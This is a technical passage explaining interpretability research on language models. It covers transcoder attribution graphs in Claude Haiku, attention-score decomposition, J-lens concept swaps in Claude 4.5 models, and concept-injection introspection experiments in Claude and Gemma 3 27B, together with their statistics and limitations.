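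Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and writes at two layers, where d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t is 0.2 and 0.1. The edge is then 3 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the target's only other incoming edge is −0.4, its input is 0.5, and it becomes active if its threshold is below 0.5. Edges can also start from the prompt's tokens or from error terms, and they can end at candidate output tokens. Error terms have no incoming edges.

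Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, they compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers all paths of two steps, A³ all paths of three steps, and so on. If a Texas feature supplies half of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

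Taking absolute values means that two inputs that cancel each other out can both rank as important, even though removing both would change nothing.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

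Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". In the graph, the Dallas group activates a Texas group, and a "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin". The model therefore seems to reason in two steps, though the researchers found that it also uses a shortcut to the answer at the same time.

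A graph that makes sense to a reader is weak evidence by itself, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by editing features in the original model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including trained dictionaries, can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

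The researchers first suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced the activity of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas group. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

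They then tried to replace Texas with California. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave them a group of California features. Suppressing the Texas group in the Dallas prompt and activating the California group made the model answer "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, which could change the answer just by damaging the model. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger edits.

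The swap has a weakness that the interchange test on GPT-2's name task doesn't have. "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so copying anything from that prompt that promotes the answer would have the same result. The researchers moved only the California features and not the separate "say Sacramento" group, so the test is convincing to the extent that those labels are right.

### What the suppression test can confirm

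These edits are made in the original model, so the graph's predictions about later features and the output can be wrong. But some of these predictions are almost certain to hold because of how the edit works.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers to edit. They compute the changed MLP outputs for that range once, hold them fixed, and let the model respond only after the last layer in the range. They also freeze the attention weights. Within the range, a later feature therefore receives only the direct effect that the graph's edge already describes.

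Suppose a graph has the path A → B → C → "Austin". Suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, but the effects on C and the answer depend on the original model's later MLPs, so they are a better test of the path. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the output as the most important evidence.

The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't redraw the graph to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing the edit. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed the answer too little. JumpReLU features are never negative in ordinary use, so these activations are off-distribution. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that stronger edits are needed because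 each group captures only part of a mechanism. That may be right, but tests with such strong edits don't show how much of the answer normally depends on the group.

### How well the predictions match

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs. A feature's influence along all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, so the intermediate steps add information.

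The correlation is encouraging, but it ignores the sign of each effect and includes some direct effects that are nearly guaranteed.

A stricter test compared how the same change affected later layers in the original model and in the local replacement. One layer after the edit, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably with each further layer. The replacement's change became gradually less accurate in direction, while its size could be very wrong, perhaps because the local replacement doesn't recompute the normalisation divisors. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects over the next few layers than for a route through most of the model.

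Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test. A toy example shows how this can happen. Two numbers in the residual stream, x and y, are always equal on ordinary text. The MLP computes ReLU(x), but the transcoder learns ReLU(y). On ordinary text the reconstruction is perfect, so the error term is zero. But if an edit lowers x from 1 to 0 and leaves y at 1, the MLP's output falls to 0 while the transcoder's stays at 1.

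In a favourable case, the arithmetic prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 2 is the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the pathways but did not predict the exact answer.

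### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small part of the mechanism.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Two scores measure how much this affects a graph. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. Completeness, which gives partial credit, is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, these scores were 0.61 and 0.80, so 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms. When Haiku refused a malware request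 whose letters were scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires noticing that these features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

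Labels are another source of error. The team at first labeled some features "a sum ending in 5" when they represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They also looked for a general "say 'during'" feature, using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, and found none active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand gets around this but adds another subjective step.

The most serious gap is probably attention. Freezing the attention weights lets the graph show what a head copies, but not why it attends to one word rather than another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph leads straight from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer "Sally", but omits the interesting part, how the model located the name. When Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph similarly linked the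 letter B to the answer "B" without showing how the model picked 1945.

### Explaining where heads attend

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain these choices. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features, a head's score for attending from one to the other splits into one term for every pair of features:

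score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the attending position, and b_j and v_j are those of feature j at the attended position. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 feature pairs, so the researchers list the largest terms first.

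They also needed to know which heads carry each edge. The number of paths through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. In exchange, they gave up the linear treatment of the MLPs, the main attraction of transcoders. Edges through an MLP may now be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied.

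In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads tended to attend to any name and also, separately, to the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model then suggested generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This edit tests where the heads attend separately from what they copy, which the original graphs couldn't do.

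The edit had to cover about 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough. Other heads probably start attending to "Sally" when the edited ones stop, as in the self-repair studies.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice, as expected. This goes further than Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla, which found heads that pick out the letter but only partly explained their behaviour.

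The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. The softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for the others are low. The researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The labels may also be specific to the prompt. In describing HeadVis, a later tool for examining heads in Haiku, Anthropic notes that a head can behave quite differently on varied text than on a particular dataset.

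Large dictionaries may not always be necessary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small interpretable subspaces in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including ones for categories of words, and divides attention scores among the subspaces.

### Testing transcoder graphs in open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of open models, which outside researchers can check more easily than Haiku. Transcoders for open models often score well. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 600-million-parameter model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts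 from the tasks under study. The figure for the 18-layer model was 50%, but Ameisen's team had removed easy prompts from that test.

Neither kind of score shows that the features respond to edits as the MLPs do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The features that nearly copy single neurons had about the same similarity on their own, and the remaining features had about 0.05.

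They also looked briefly at two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This suggests that the connections that shorten cross-layer graphs may not exist in the original model. The evidence is preliminary and comes from models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, so it may not apply to Haiku's much larger transcoder.

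The finding of two-step reasoning about Dallas looks more secure than the method in general. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built their graphs from the model's own neurons, so the step through Texas can't be an artifact of a transcoder. *ADAG* also groups and labels the parts of such graphs automatically, which would remove some of the researcher's discretion. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that removing the contributions of a few neuron-like features cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The model therefore relies on at least some of the features that transcoders find, though in this case examining the neurons would have revealed them too.

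### A change of priorities

The two largest teams doing this kind of research have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

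Much of the case for the change rests on urgency rather than new evidence against attribution graphs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic also increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. The team has had more success both in uncovering unwritten reasoning and in investigating incidents with tools that translate a model's activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

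## Swapping an unspoken intermediate concept in Claude

Five months before this change of priorities, the same team published a way to read and edit activations without mapping the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to read neurons. Gurnee's team used it to find concepts that Claude relies on without writing them, and to swap one such concept for another. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the brain activity that people can describe and control, but readers can judge the experiments without that comparison.

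### One matrix for all the later layers

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. The Jacobian gives the effect of a very small change there on the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues computed this on 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here E is the average over the texts, every starting position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. This gives one matrix per layer, the same for every prompt.

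Averaging keeps the effects a direction has in most contexts. Suppose that moving the residual stream in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every context, and raises the score for "eight" by 3 only in the one context in 100 that involves counting legs. The average effects are 1 and 0.03, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". The researchers want this result because they are looking for what an activation generally disposes the model to say, regardless of how the model uses it in the current prompt.

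Averaging also cancels out effects that change sign between contexts. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, however much the model relies on that direction.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

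where W_U is the output matrix and "norm" is the final normalisation. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves h unchanged, and it works less well in earlier layers. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars" and then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". (The layer numbers in this study run from 0 to 100, so they are percentages of the model's depth.)

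The J-lens replaces all the later layers with one matrix, so it shows the overall effect of a change but not what each layer contributes. The matrix contains a 6 whether one layer doubles a signal and the next triples it, or the first leaves it unchanged and the second multiplies it by six. Because the matrix is an average of slopes, it may also be inaccurate for large edits. A readout therefore only suggests which concepts to test by editing.

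### Exchanging two coordinates

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. To swap "spider" for "ant", let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for those words, v_s and v_t. The edit is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the state's coordinates along the two vectors, and σ exchanges them. The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors usually aren't at right angles.

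For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). This h is 3v_s + v_t, plus 5 in the third dimension, so c is (3, 1). Swapping the two entries of c gives v_s + 3v_t, still with 5 in the third dimension, or (2.8, 2.4, 5).

The change to h can also be written as (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). Its size depends on how much more strongly the state contains the first concept than the second. If neither is present, both coordinates are zero and the swap does nothing.

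### Spiders and ants

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens readout in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer became "6".

Another swap changed both a rhyme and the word before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with a line ending in "the coming fight". The readout already contained "fight" at the start of that second line. Swapping it for "light" gave a line ending in "morning light".

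Gurnee and colleagues then tested the swap on 50 prompts that, like the spider prompt, need one unspoken intermediate step. They picked each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original and counted a success if the matching answer became the most likely token. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

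These results show that the swap affects the model's answer. Unlike the California swap in the Dallas prompt, it uses no features taken from a prompt that has the new answer. But the vector for "ant" comes from average effects on the model's later output, so it might contain a little of "6". In that case, the swap would promote "6" directly, and the model might never use the intermediate concept.

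### When each swap takes effect

To test whether the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained some of the answer, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, such as "8" for "6", and applied both kinds of swap at different ranges of layers. If it did, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

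Suppose that layer 60 turns "spider" into "8" and that later layers use only the number. Swapping "spider" for "ant" then changes the answer to "6" before layer 60 but not after it. Swapping "8" for "6" changes the answer after layer 60 but not before it, because neither number is there yet. If we made each swap across all the layers at once, we would get "6" both times and couldn't tell the intermediate concept from the answer. Swapping at different layers shows the order of the steps, but not which heads or MLPs carry them out.

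Arithmetic gives a more detailed ordering. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42 on the way. The researchers compared the J-lens readouts with a separate patching experiment that added the difference between average activations for two values at a single layer:

| Value | Reaches the top of the readout | Patching it changes the answer |
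|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | In the final layers | Only in the last few layers |

The patching didn't use J-lens vectors, so the agreement isn't simply a product of the lens.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 also show that later layers compute with these values. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. An edit that just pushed a number towards the output would not give a different, correctly calculated answer in each case.

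### Clamping one part of a concept

Besides J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues used a second kind of vector, which they call a probe, to represent intermediate concepts. For 90 two-step prompts, they made each probe by averaging the activations on prompts that imply the same intermediate and subtracting the average for all intermediates. They then split the probe into a J-lens part, which is the best approximation they could find using 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

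| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part clamped | 6% |

Clamping freezes directions instead of whole components. Here the researchers froze the intermediate's J-lens coordinates while swapping the remainder. By itself, the 28% could mean that the remainder has its own route to the answer. The fall to 6% under clamping suggests that the remainder mostly works by changing the J-lens coordinates in later layers, which then change the answer. As with the timing test, distinguishing the two possible routes takes a second intervention that affects them differently.

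However, clamping also keeps the original concept in place, so it still supports the original answer. If the remainder adds 2 to the new answer's score while the clamped coordinates add 3 to the old one's, the model still gives the old answer, even though the remainder has a direct effect. The 6% is therefore the share of answers that still changed, not a measure of how much of the remainder's influence bypasses the clamped coordinates.

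### The same swap under different questions

If later layers compute from the swapped concept, the same edit should change the answers to several questions, each to match the new concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. This is better evidence than a single changed answer, because the edit was identical each time and no one answer fits all three questions.

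The researchers call this property broadcast and tested it with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101. At the original strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials on countries and none of the 48 on number words.

Failures were most common when the original concept was weakly present in the J-lens. This is unsurprising because, under the swap formula, a small coordinate usually gives a small edit. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original word, but the new answer often moved up the ranking. Many of these edits may have been in the right direction but too weak.

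A swap may therefore fail even when the model uses the concept. The model may represent the concept in a direction that differs from the J-lens vector for the word, or the relevant computation may happen outside the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applies to the number words. The arithmetic swaps worked, so the problem can't apply to all numbers.

Some failures clearly occur because the lens has vectors only for single tokens. Asked about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change this. The researchers built vectors for the whole names from contexts where each name was about to appear, and swapping those changed the answer to "German".

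### Spanish passages

A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named its language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" on the tokens of the question:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
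| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer changed with the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often for every kind of task.

The language of a passage therefore seems to affect the model's output by at least two routes. But the swap didn't edit the passage's tokens, which attention heads can copy from when the model continues the text. The result shows that continuing in Spanish doesn't depend on the edited coordinate at the question tokens, though the same coordinate could still play a role elsewhere.

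A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but numbers were almost absent from the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines, but this isn't strong evidence by itself because those coordinates held little to swap. The model's ability to use the length without it appearing in the readout is more informative.

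### Finding variables and finding algorithms

At Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, publicly reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate values and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it.

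Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find the algorithm computing them, and describes the J-lens as "very much about variable interpretability". In the arithmetic problem, the variables include 21, 42 and 49. Swapping them shows that the later layers double the first and add 7 to the second, at least for the numbers tested. The swaps don't show how the neurons do the multiplication, which could involve a lookup table or several approximate calculations combined.

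Gurnee and colleagues also built an attribution graph for this problem from J-lens vectors, and most of the influence on the answer ran through nodes that couldn't be identified with the lens. The first addition, 4 + 17, was almost entirely missing from the graph. The graph contained the sum, 21, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do this addition outside the J-lens directions.

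Nanda also expects errors in the vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose a J-lens vector is 0.8 times the true concept direction plus 0.6 times an unrelated, perpendicular direction. If the state contains 5 units of the concept and none of the unrelated direction, the lens reads 4, which is close enough to detect the concept. But removing the state's component along the J-lens vector leaves 1.8 units of the concept and adds −2.4 units of the unrelated direction. A stronger edit would remove more of the concept but also add more of the error, which later layers might respond to.

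### Replications on open models

Anthropic released its code, and the lens takes fairly little compute because ten texts work nearly as well as 1,000. *J-Space* (2026) reports a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "Spiders" was the top J-lens token in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed in layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The reproduction covers reading the concept but not swapping it, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept.

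Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested swaps as well as readouts on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the finding that English words can be intermediates for answers in other languages. In Claude, for example, swapping "big" for "long" in the middle layers had changed a Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). They could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

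The result for two-step factual questions is the most relevant to the spider experiment. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that some pairs, such as France and Paris, were too closely related. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, the model could produce "Paris" by adding the two, without separately looking up France's capital. Swapping "France" would then partly swap the answer too. The timing results count against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen experiment doesn't rule it out for Qwen.

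The lens may also have revealed something about an algorithm in Qwen. The model's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), and these appeared in the readout when it processed puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda suggests that the tokens may represent a procedure for working out what kind of text the model is reading, but they could also indicate confusion. The team chose the test prompts because the tokens were prominent in them. Removing the vectors, rather than steering against them, had little effect.

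## Injected concepts that a model reports noticing

Gurnee's team read and edited Claude's activations and found concepts that the model was using. In concept injection, other researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's residual stream and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The edit is ordinary steering, but a correct answer seems to require the later layers to do more than pass the concept along, though researchers disagree about whether it does.

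### Asking a model about an edit

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the original experiments, from late 2025. To make a vector for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then added the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

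Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. Other Claude models did worse.

Lindsey asked the model whether there was an injected thought, rather than "What are you thinking about?", because a vector for "love" could make the model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" just by raising that word's score. There is no obvious reason why the same vector would favour "yes" in answer to a yes-or-no question. The model also reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text, as a steered model might when it restarts an off-topic answer.

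In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than in the detection experiment, which worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. The two behaviours therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have identified either.

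### Why a correct report is not enough

The simplest alternative is that injecting any vector pushes the model towards "yes". Suppose it adds 6 to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", whatever the question. If those are the only possible answers, the results might be:

| Question | Logit difference before | Chance of "yes" | Logit difference after | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
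| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | 1 | 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | 0.0006% | −6 | 0.2% |

The edit had the same effect on both questions, but someone who counted only the answers would conclude that the model can detect injections. Lindsey tested unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. Sridharan (2026) points out in *Introspection or entropy?* that this doesn't rule out a general push toward "yes", because the model may start out too sure of its answers to the unrelated questions for the push to change them.

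Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a more general problem. An edit may cause an accurate report by a path that doesn't go through the state being reported. Suppose an edit sets a state s to 1 and separately makes the model report that s is 1. The report is correct, but if we freeze s at 0 and repeat the edit, the model still reports 1, so the report didn't depend on s.

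Naming an injected concept is open to this objection because the vector can raise the score of the concept's name. Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, since a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. That is a good reason to study detection separately, but the vector could still push the model towards "yes" in general. Researchers have to look at the layers in between to rule that out.

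### Detection in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of the route from injection to report. It is mainly about Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers and publicly available transcoders. The researchers made vectors for 500 concepts, including bread, justice and orchids, and added them at layer 37. The model reported an injection on about 39% of trials with a vector and on none without one.

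To measure naming separately from detection, the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue. In one set of trials, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Detection worked best when they added the vector in the middle layers, while naming improved as they added it in later layers. We would expect this if naming mostly means reading out the vector, which a late layer can do with little further processing.

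The researchers tested whether the detected vectors simply contain more of one direction that favours "yes". They defined this direction as the average difference between vectors that the model usually detected and vectors that it usually missed. When they replaced each usually detected vector's component along this direction with one from a usually missed vector, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping that component and replacing everything else lowered detection to 44.4%, so the direction is important but contains only part of the signal.

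In a second test, the researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. If detection depended on a single direction, these opposite vectors would change the relevant score by equal amounts in opposite directions, so at most one could trigger detection. Yet both did so for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected when each was injected alone. For pairs that it usually missed, the figure was 3.2%.

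Both A − B and B − A turn some "no" answers into "yes". This is strong evidence against a single "yes" direction. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises an injection, because a large edit in any direction might make the model's answer less certain, which would also turn some "no" answers into "yes".

### Gate features that favour "no"

To find which layers matter for detection, the researchers replaced each later MLP's output, one at a time, with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into an ordinary one. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

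Layer 45 is therefore the main site, but more than half of the detections remained without it. Ablating one layer at a time can also miss layers that compensate for each other, as GPT-2's name-copying heads do.

The researchers next used transcoders to split the MLPs into features. They scored each feature by how much it directly favours "yes" over "no":

score = (w_dec · (u_yes − u_no)) × activation

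Here w_dec is the vector that the feature writes, and u_yes and u_no are the output matrix's vectors for the two answers. The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". Many gates are active on text just before or inside a negative answer. The strongest gate, in layer 45, is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injected vector grows in either direction.

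They edited the gates in two ways, on 100 concepts with ten trials each:

| Run | Gates | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | As they are | 39.5% |
| Injection | Reset to their values without an injection | 10.1% |
| No injection | Set to their values under injection | Up to 25.1% |

When the first edit freezes the gates, about three-quarters of the detections disappear, so most detection depends on the gates becoming less active. In the second edit, this change is enough to produce some detections without the rest of the injection. Naming depends much less on the gates, and its rate falls only from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers reset them.

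The researchers chose the gates because they favour "no", but that choice didn't guarantee the result, since resetting a feature does nothing unless the injection has changed it. For comparison, resetting the 200 features that most favour "yes" barely affected detection, and copying their injected values into ordinary runs produced almost no detection. In Gemma, an injection therefore seems to lead to "yes" mainly by removing support for "no".

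### Many weak features upstream

A single transcoder feature can't make a gate's activity fall in both directions. It computes one weighted sum of its input, so if its activity falls when the vector is added, it can't also fall when the vector is subtracted. A gate therefore needs other features in between. In the simplest case, with s as the strength of the injection along one direction:

gate = ReLU(4 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s))

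The gate is 4 when s is 0, and 1 when s is 3 or −3. One inner unit handles positive values of s and the other handles negative ones, so removing the first returns the gate to 4 when s is 3 but makes no difference when s is −3. A model that responds to thousands of directions would need many such units, most of them irrelevant to any particular concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the term "evidence carriers" for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output reduces the gate's input. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the vector is for "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text.

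For six example concepts, ablating all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Ablating features with weak estimated effects on the gate changed little. The researchers selected the carriers for suppressing the gate, so an increase was expected, but its size suggests that the carriers together account for much of the suppression.

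At this stage, no small set of carriers is necessary or sufficient for detection. Ablating the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, and copying them into ordinary runs also had little effect. The route may be diffuse because each concept activates different carriers, because the carriers are redundant, or both.

The gate's activity is also a weak predictor of which concepts the model detects (its correlation with detection was −0.228). Ablating the carriers raised that activity both for "trees", which the model detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. A statistical model that used 4,500 features from the layers after the injection explained 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for one that used only the injected vectors. The later layers therefore seem to compute something relevant that isn't easy to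 read from the vector.

The researchers also used a method they call steering attribution, which splits the total effect of increasing the injection strength into contributions from individual features. Layer 45 again contributed most among the MLPs, with an early contribution from layers 38 and 39. In the graph for "bread", features for food and features unrelated to the concept both led through evidence carriers to the same gate. These results agree with the ablations, but both analyses rely on transcoders, which may respond to an edit differently from the MLPs they imitate.

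The role of attention is also unclear. No single head seems critical, but the attention layers collectively help to pass the signal on.

### Where the default "no" comes from

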